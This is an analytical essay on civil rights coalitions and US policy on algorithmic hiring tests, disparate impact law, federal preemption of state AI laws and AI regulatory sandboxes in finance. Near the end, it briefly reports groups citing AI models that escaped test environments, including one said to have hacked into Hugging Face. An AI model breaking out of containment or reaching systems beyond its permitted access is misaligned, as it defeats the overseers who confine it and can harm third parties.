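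The drafters also went beyond the 2020 text by proposing to ban some methods outright. The ban would cover analysis of facial features, body language, tone of voice, emotional state and personality, so it would have made all the personality tests in Upturn's study unlawful, however well they performed in an audit. The enforcement agency could add methods to the list but could not remove those already named. The ban is the most contestable part of the document. Rieke and colleagues had cited reviews showing that personality tests predict job performance less well than other assessments. That is a good reason to require proof that a test is valid, but a weaker reason to ban the test even if its validity is proven.

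Finally, employers and vendors would be jointly liable for discrimination, so a worker could recover the full damages from either. At present each can blame the other, since the vendor designed the test and the employer decided how to use it. Each successful plaintiff, including each member of a class action, could collect at least $500 per violation, so a class of 10,000 rejected applicants could collect at least $5 million. Employers with fewer than 15 full-time workers would not be liable for a vendor's violations.

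### Jared and lacrosse

Validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The drafters illustrated their worry about validity with a résumé screener whose vendor found that being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse were the two best indicators of job performance.

The program may have been right about the data, even though being named Jared does not make an applicant better at the job. If a company has mostly hired and promoted men from prosperous schools, facts associated with such men will also be associated with success there. Links can also appear by chance. A program that checks 1,000 irrelevant facts for a link with performance will find about 50 that pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance.

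The federal rules on hiring tests are less strict about correlation. Four agencies jointly adopted the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which allow three kinds of evidence that a test is valid. One is data showing that the test predicts, or is significantly correlated with, important elements of job performance. The 2022 drafters would still accept correlation as evidence, but only with an explanation of why the trait should predict ability to do the work.

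"Jared" clearly fails that test. Lacrosse is less clear, because a vendor could say that team sports teach cooperation. The duty to use the least discriminatory valid method then becomes important because, if cooperation matters, an employer can probably measure it in a way that doesn't depend on which school a person attended.

### A worked example

Suppose an employer gives a test to 200 applicants from one group and 100 from another. In the first group, 100 people (50%) pass, and in the second, 35 people (35%) pass. The ratio of the two pass rates is 35/50, or 0.70. With a second, equally valid test, 50% of the first group and 45% of the second would pass, a ratio of 0.90.

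Under the Uniform Guidelines' four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, a substantial gap between groups that the employer has to justify. Only the first test falls below that mark, so the employer would have to validate it, and the validity study should include a search for alternatives. Where two tests are about equally valid, the Code of Federal Regulations states that the employer "should use" the one with less adverse impact, so the Guidelines favour the second test as well.

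They still allow an employer to keep using the first test if it made a reasonable effort to find alternatives but missed the second. Agencies also usually look at the result of the whole hiring process before its parts. If the employer went on to hire 20 people from the first group and 9 from the second, the overall rates would be 10% and 9%, and an agency would normally not challenge the test.

Under the 2020 principles, employers would audit a hiring test, publish the results and show that the test measures something the job requires. The principles contain no ratio and do not expressly require employers to switch to a fairer test that works equally well.

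Under the 2022 Standards, the employer could not use the first test unless it removed the gap, because a test is not the least discriminatory valid method when an equally valid one has a smaller gap. The overall hiring figures would not excuse the test, because the audit applies to each procedure. The Standards call for at least one test of statistical significance and one of effect size instead of the four-fifths mark, and leave it to the enforcement agency to decide how large a disparity counts.

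Both measures are needed. For the first test, 45% of all applicants pass, so the usual significance calculation is

(0.50 − 0.35) / √(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/200 + 1/100)) ≈ 2.5.

Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 70 times. The second test's score is only 0.8, which chance would produce about four times in ten. If 100 times as many people took the second test and passed at the same rates, the ratio would still be 0.90, but the score would be 8.2, which chance is very unlikely to produce. At a company as large as Walmart, almost any gap is statistically significant, so someone has to decide whether it is big enough to matter. An agency that set a strict limit could require the employer to justify the second test too.

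Federal policy has since moved the other way. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) took the view that only practices with no plausible link to the job can create liability for disparate impact. Under that view, the employer could probably keep the first test. The EEOC planned to rescind its part of the Guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026, according to the National Law Review. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that the Civil Rights Act itself still protects workers from AI screening that creates unfair barriers. She chaired the EEOC when it began applying existing law to such tools.

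### The case for algorithmic tests

Defenders of machine-learned tests think the coalition should compare them with traditional standardised tests. Large employers have used those for most of a century, and they often produce wide racial gaps, especially tests of general cognitive ability. Many industrial psychologists came to believe that employers had to give up either some validity or some diversity. Machine learning might let employers avoid that choice, because a developer can build hundreds of versions of a test and keep one that predicts well and has a small gap. On this view, computers are unusually good at the search for a less discriminatory alternative, which the coalition wants auditors to carry out.

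The best evidence for this comes from pymetrics, a company that sold game-like assessments of "soft skills". In 2019 and 2020 it built 60 models for 26 employers and used them on about 400,000 candidates. The average ratio of recommendation rates was 0.93 for Black and white candidates, 0.97 for Hispanic and white candidates, and 0.98 for women and men, all well above four-fifths. The company's own staff produced the analysis and had a commercial interest in the result, but few vendors have released comparable figures on real applicants.

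The figures are better evidence on discrimination than on validity. To check accuracy, pymetrics tested whether a model trained on some of an employer's successful workers could recognise the others. It did not follow the recommended candidates to see whether they did the job well. A model could pass the accuracy test by relying on a trait unrelated to job performance, such as being named Jared, though the limit on gaps between groups reduces this risk.

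The ratios also depend on where the employer sets the cut-off. The pymetrics models recommended candidates who scored above the 50th percentile. Suppose two groups' scores follow normal curves, and the second group's average is a tenth of a standard deviation lower. With the cut-off at the first group's median, the ratio is 0.92. If the employer raises the cut-off so that only the top 5% of the first group pass, the ratio falls to 0.81. A company with thousands of applicants for a few jobs could have a much larger disparity than the difference in averages suggests.

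Even so, the results pose a problem for the 2022 Standards. The ban would probably have covered the pymetrics assessments whatever their ratios, because they drew partly on personality measures. An employer might then return to an older cognitive test with a wider gap. The Standards would allow that test if no valid method that discriminated less remained, and the ban would have removed one possible alternative.

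### From model rules to complaints

The Standards have no legal force. Their drafters offered them as a model for legislators, industry groups and employers. New York City's 2021 law on automated hiring tools predates them and is much weaker. It requires a yearly independent audit and a public summary of the results by race and sex, but an employer may keep using a tool however large the gap in results between groups.

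The ACLU has also tried to use existing law. In May 2024 it complained to the Federal Trade Commission that Aon, a large consultancy and insurance broker, had deceived employers by marketing three hiring assessments as free of bias: a personality test, a video interview tool and a game that measures cognitive ability. According to the ACLU, questions about traits such as positivity and emotional awareness could screen out autistic people and people with depression or anxiety while revealing little about their ability to do the job. The ACLU also filed charges with the EEOC against Aon and an employer on behalf of an autistic applicant. Aon replied that its assessments followed legal and professional guidelines.

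The ACLU could challenge the vendor directly by complaining about deceptive marketing, without first proving that a particular employer had discriminated. But the Federal Trade Commission is free to ignore such complaints. Under the 2022 Standards, the applicant could have sued Aon and the employer together, and they would have had to show that the test was valid.

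## Demands to the White House and Congress, 2019 to 2026

In early 2019, the United States had no general law on what companies may do with personal data, and committees in both chambers of Congress were debating one. The coalition asked Congress to write civil rights into it. On 13 February, 44 groups by EPIC's count told the leaders of four committees that any such law should be consistent with the 2014 principles. All fourteen original signers took part, a few under new names or through a sister organisation, and this time EPIC and Upturn signed too.

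The signers cited harms ranging from voter suppression aimed at African Americans to predatory student and payday loans (copy published by the National Consumer Law Center, 2019). They wanted companies to disclose how they used personal information in automated decisions and to guard against disparate impacts in advance. They also addressed enforcement, which the 2014 principles had left out. They wanted a government agency to have the power to write detailed rules, and a private right of action so that anyone harmed could sue without waiting for officials to act. The signers explained that most civil rights laws let individuals sue because marginalised communities had not been able to rely on the government to defend their rights.

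In 2024 the coalition turned against the American Privacy Rights Act after its drafters removed civil rights protections and rules on auditing algorithms. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *More than 50 groups send letter to House Energy and Commerce leadership* lists 56 organisations, including the ACLU, the Leadership Conference and EPIC. They asked the House committee to postpone its markup, the meeting where members amend a bill and vote on it, and wrote that "the bill should not advance" unless the provisions were restored.

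The coalition arguably should have accepted the weaker bill. Its limits on data collection would have left companies with less data to use for discrimination, and existing civil rights law would still have applied. Refusing makes more sense if Congress was unlikely to return to the subject after passing a law. The House committee cancelled the markup and Congress never passed the bill, but House Republican leaders had their own objections to it, so the coalition doesn't deserve much of the credit or blame.

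### The 2021 letter and its memos

On 13 July 2021, six months into Joe Biden's presidency, the ACLU, the Leadership Conference and Upturn led a coalition letter to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. *Proposals for the Biden Administration to Address Technology's Role in Discrimination*, by Yu, Rieke and Duarte, reproduces the letter and lists its 27 signers, who did not include EPIC. The signers complained that guidance from Donald Trump's first term directing agencies to encourage AI innovation was still in force. A new federal task force on AI research had no members whose work focused on algorithmic bias or civil liberties.

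They asked the office to help agencies find out how government policy on AI holds back people of colour, to give civil rights experts and affected communities seats on official bodies, and to fund research on preventing discrimination. Three accompanying memos to agencies set out detailed proposals on hiring, housing and financial services. Not every signer endorsed all of them.

Eight organisations signed the ACLU's 2021 hiring memo, *Addressing Technology's Role in Hiring Discrimination*. They noted that the EEOC, by its own account, had not acted on any complaint about new hiring technology by January 2021. They therefore wanted the EEOC to study the tools itself and its commissioners to open cases on their own initiative. They also wanted the Labor Department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, which audited several thousand government contractors a year, to start asking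 contractors which tests they used. And they called for updating the 1978 Uniform Guidelines, which do not address disability or age discrimination.

The signers also wanted employers to count as applicants the people who start an online application but give up because the site is inaccessible to them. Suppose 100 disabled people start an application, 40 give up because the site does not work with their screen readers, and 30 of the other 60 pass. An employer that counts only completed applications will record a pass rate of 50%, though only 30% of the people who started got through.

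Later that year more than 80 organisations, now including EPIC, took the same complaints to Susan Rice, who ran the White House Domestic Policy Council. In the Leadership Conference's *Letter to Ambassador Rice on Civil Rights and AI*, they also asked that federally funded programmes using AI comply with anti-discrimination law. They called demographic data essential for documenting inequality, a statement close to the sentence the coalition had cut from its principles in 2020.

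### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

In October 2021 Eric Lander and Alondra Nelson, two of the three officials who had received the July letter, proposed a bill of rights for AI. A year later their office, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). The timing suggests that the coalition had some influence, but the office had also spent the year hearing from industry, academics and the public.

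The Blueprint has five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. It defines algorithmic discrimination to include unjustified "different treatment or impacts", which covers both disparate treatment and disparate impact. It calls for developers and users of a system to test for disparities before and after deployment, and for an independent evaluator's results to be made public "whenever possible". It goes further on personal data than the coalition did in 2020, calling for companies to ask people's permission and respect their decisions about how data is used.

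The Blueprint gave the coalition less on policing, since it accepted that notice might be inappropriate where police needed to protect sources and methods. It also did little about the 2021 requests for research money and seats on official bodies. Its main weakness, like that of the 2014 principles, was that no one had to follow it. A disclaimer near the front describes it as "non-binding" and says it "does not constitute U.S. government policy".

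In the Leadership Conference's 2023 *Letter to the White House on Forthcoming AI Executive Order*, nine organisations asked Biden to make the Blueprint binding on all federal agencies, contractors and grantees, with no exemption for law enforcement or national security. Agencies would submit plans within 90 days and comply fully within a year. The signatories include the NAACP and the Center for Democracy & Technology, but not the ACLU, EPIC or Upturn.

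Biden's order of 30 October 2023 led to a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget in March 2024 that met much of the demand, although the order did not make the Blueprint binding. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to test any AI that affected people's rights, look for discrimination and reduce it, notify people of adverse decisions and offer human review. An agency that could not comply had to stop using the system unless it obtained an extension or a waiver. The memorandum exempted national security systems.

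Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Several measures the coalition had asked for were also revoked.

| Demand | Federal response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Ask contractors about their hiring tests (2021) | The Labor Department added this to its audits in 2023 | In January 2025 Trump revoked the order that authorised its race and sex audits |
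| Advise employers and vendors on discriminatory effects (2021) | The EEOC issued guidance in 2022 and 2023 | The EEOC removed the guidance from its website in January 2025 |
| Update the Uniform Guidelines (2021) | No update | In 2026 the EEOC planned to rescind its part of them |
| Make the Blueprint binding on agencies (2023) | The budget office set rules for agencies' own AI in 2024 | A replacement in April 2025 kept testing and human appeals but dropped the specific duty to reduce discrimination |

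Agencies had made these changes without new legislation, so a new president could undo them without Congress.

### Why intent is hard to prove

On 23 April 2025 Trump also ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. The administration argues that liability for unequal results pushes employers to balance their workforces by race, which is itself unequal treatment. This argument has some merit, because an employer afraid of being sued over any gap in pass rates has a motive to adjust the results by race. But an employer can defend a gap by showing that the test is related to the job. Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination statute in 1991, so the order could not repeal it, and workers can still sue under it. They now have much less help from federal investigators, and the Justice Department's narrow reading of the law in June 2026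 may make their cases harder to win.

The coalition replied in the Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026), dated 16 July. Its 30 signers wanted Congress to write disparate impact liability for AI into law, for both the companies that develop a system and those that use it. Without such liability, they wrote, people would have to show that an AI system had discriminated intentionally, "something nearly impossible to prove".

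US courts generally require someone who alleges intentional discrimination to show that a decision-maker chose a policy because it would harm a group. Showing that the decision-maker knew about the harm is not enough. A hiring program may involve no such choice. The résumé screener that favoured lacrosse players could rank white applicants higher even though nobody at the company had decided to reject anyone because of race. A lawyer could not find evidence of motive in the program's numerical weights, as they might in a prejudiced manager's emails.

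The signers added that a rule based on intent would make companies safer in court if they never tested their software for bias, because testing might create evidence against them. They compared biased software with other unsafe products, whose makers can't escape liability by saying that they meant no harm.

"Nearly impossible" overstates the difficulty of proving disparate treatment for some systems. In a letter to senators, Common Cause and others (2026) cite research by the National Fair Housing Alliance in which leading language models steered Black home buyers towards areas of lower economic opportunity. Researchers can test a chatbot that is told the buyer's race by changing only that detail and comparing the answers. A consistent difference would be good evidence of disparate treatment, though a court might still ask what the company had intended. The coalition's claim is stronger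 for software that never receives a person's race and relies on substitutes for it.

The ACLU, EPIC and Upturn are not on the July letter's published list of signers. Their absence isn't evidence that they disagreed with the letter, and the ACLU joined the Leadership Conference in another letter on AI two weeks later.

### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

As federal protection shrank, the coalition depended more on the states. On 22 May 2025 the House passed a budget bill, H.R. 1, that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI or automated decision systems. Federal law that overrides state or local law is said to preempt it, and this was an extreme form of preemption because the bill contained no federal rules to replace the state ones. The Senate Commerce Committee then made the ban on enforcement a condition for receiving federal broadband money.

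Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025) reported the coalition's response on 12 June. The ACLU, EPIC and Upturn signed *The Leadership Conference Letter With 50+ Signatures to U.S. Senate Opposing Ban*, which names some of the laws at risk. Colorado, Washington and Virginia require independent tests or accuracy standards for facial recognition. Six of the seven people known to have been misidentified by the technology were Black. Alabama, Colorado and New Mexico require political advertisers to disclose their use of AI. The signers also thought that "automated decision systems" could mean any computerised system, so a company might resist an ordinary civil rights or consumer claim because software was involved.

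They wanted senators to remove the ban completely and wrote that it "cannot be saved through edits". The Leadership Conference also opposed a revised version offered by Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn. In *The Leadership Conference Urges Senators to Vote "NO" on Cruz-Blackburn Amendment 2602*, it warned that it would include the vote in its ratings of senators.

The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1. Like the coalition, powerful state officials had opposed it. The ACLU cited a protest by 17 Republican governors, and Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) describes a campaign by state lawmakers and attorneys general from both parties. Republican senators probably cared more about those officials' objections than about the coalition's.

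Supporters of the ban then failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the order set up a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funds. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, replied that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. EPIC gave a similar answer in July 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation could override laws like Colorado's AI Act.

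Butler is right that a president can't repeal a state law by order, but lawsuits and funding threats can still put pressure on a state. In May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law based mainly on notice. The original act was one of the laws the coalition had tried to protect. EPIC complained that the new version removed many of the safety and testing requirements.

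### The case for one national rule

A vendor usually sells the same hiring test across the country. If three states define bias differently and require different audits, the vendor has to run all three audits or design the test for the strictest state. A large company can afford this more easily than a start-up, even if the start-up's test is fairer. The strictest state may also set the rules for people who cannot vote there. A good national law would avoid these problems and protect people in states that have no such law.

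Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) proposes a moderate form of preemption. It would be temporary, to give Congress time to write a national framework, and existing laws and federal agencies would remain in place. In March 2026 the White House proposed a framework with a "minimally burdensome national standard", which Independent Women (2026) and allied groups welcomed.

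The coalition said little about the cost of following many state laws. It argued that Congress was not offering enough in exchange for blocking them. Maya Wiley, the Leadership Conference's president, said in *The Leadership Conference Denounces Executive Order Blocking State and Local AI Laws* that it could never support a ban on local protections while there were "no federal safeguards to speak of". She backed the AI Civil Rights Act, a bill that would prohibit discriminatory algorithms and require independent evaluations.

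The promise that existing laws would still apply is also less reassuring when the administration is trying to narrow one of the most important of them, disparate impact. A temporary ban on state laws could do lasting damage if companies adopted flawed systems during it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had drafted such a plan. In a letter published by Check My Ads, AI Now, Access Now and other groups asked Congress to reject it and to set "a strong federal floor" on which states could build. Federal employment discrimination law already lets states give workers more protection than it does.

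A floor would sacrifice much of the uniformity that companies want, because they would still have to follow stricter state laws. The coalition's objection is very strong against the 2025 ban, which included no national rule. It would be weaker against a law with most of what the July 2026 signers asked for: independent audits for disparate impact, limits on how much data companies collect and keep, a private right of action, and enforcement by both the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general.

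Congress was not close to passing such a law. On 5 August 2026 the Leadership Conference's technology centre and seven other groups called a Senate Commerce Committee markup "a missed opportunity", because the bills improved privacy for people under 18 but did nothing about discrimination by AI (Leadership Conference, *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup*, 2026). They also cited the centre's own poll, in which 75% of respondents wanted companies that use AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing to prove that it does not discriminate. The requirement seems popular, but the poll question, as the groups summarise it, does not mention the cost.

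### Waivers for AI in finance

The coalition also opposed a section of the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, a cryptocurrency bill. The section would create "AI Innovation Labs", where financial companies could test AI products under regulatory waivers. According to the ACLU (2026), the waivers could cover any rule from a financial regulator, including rules on privacy and civil rights. A lender might then turn someone down without giving the notice normally required.

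Sixty-four groups opposed a similar House bill in December 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *AI sandbox bill would lead to lending discrimination, consumer harm* (2025). On 31 July 2026, 78 groups, including the ACLU and the Leadership Conference, told Senate leaders in a letter that banks did not need an exemption because they already used AI for underwriting and customer service within existing law (Americans for Financial Reform, *Letters to Congress*, 2026).

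The public would have learned little from this scheme, a type often called a regulatory sandbox. The usual argument for sandboxes is that officials can watch a new product on a limited scale and learn whether an old rule still makes sense. Common Cause, the Leadership Conference and seven other groups noted in their letter of 14 September that the required reports to Congress could not name the companies taking part. They also said that a waiver could let a lender stop collecting the race data that regulators use to detect mortgage discrimination, or protect it from enforcement even if evidence showed that it had rejected Black applicants who were as creditworthy as white ones. These are worst cases, because an agency would have to approve each waiver.

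The nine groups also cited AI models that had escaped from test environments, including an OpenAI model that hacked into Hugging Face, an AI company's website, in July 2026. This is a poor argument against the section because the groups confuse two kinds of sandbox. The OpenAI model broke out of a computer environment meant to contain it, whereas a lending model in a regulatory sandbox would already be dealing with real customers and could harm them without escaping.

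The ACLU, AI Now and the Center for Democracy & Technology joined a separate letter, which the center's *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI* (2026) summarises. On 15 September the Clarity Act failed to advance by 49 votes to 50, short of the 60 it needed. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reported that all the Democrats and four Republicans had opposed it. Senators were voting on the whole cryptocurrency bill, so the result is weak evidence of their views on the AI section.

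### The FRONTIER Act

The next preemption dispute will probably be over the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill from Obernolte and Trahan. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, third-party auditing and incident reporting. States could still regulate the organisations that use AI, and laws that apply to everyone would remain in force. On 19 November 2026 Trahan published an explanation of the bill that goes further towards the coalition's position by calling for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027.

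The bill's effect on hiring tests depends largely on who counts as a "developer". A state could still require employers to audit the tests they use. But if a court decided that a test's vendor was a developer, the bill as introduced might block a new state law requiring the vendor to pay for an outside audit. Trahan's floor would save that law only if it was more protective than the federal one. That may be hard to judge if, for example, one law requires a yearly audit with published results and the other requires a confidential audit every three months. Broadband Breakfast lists who would decide as an open question.
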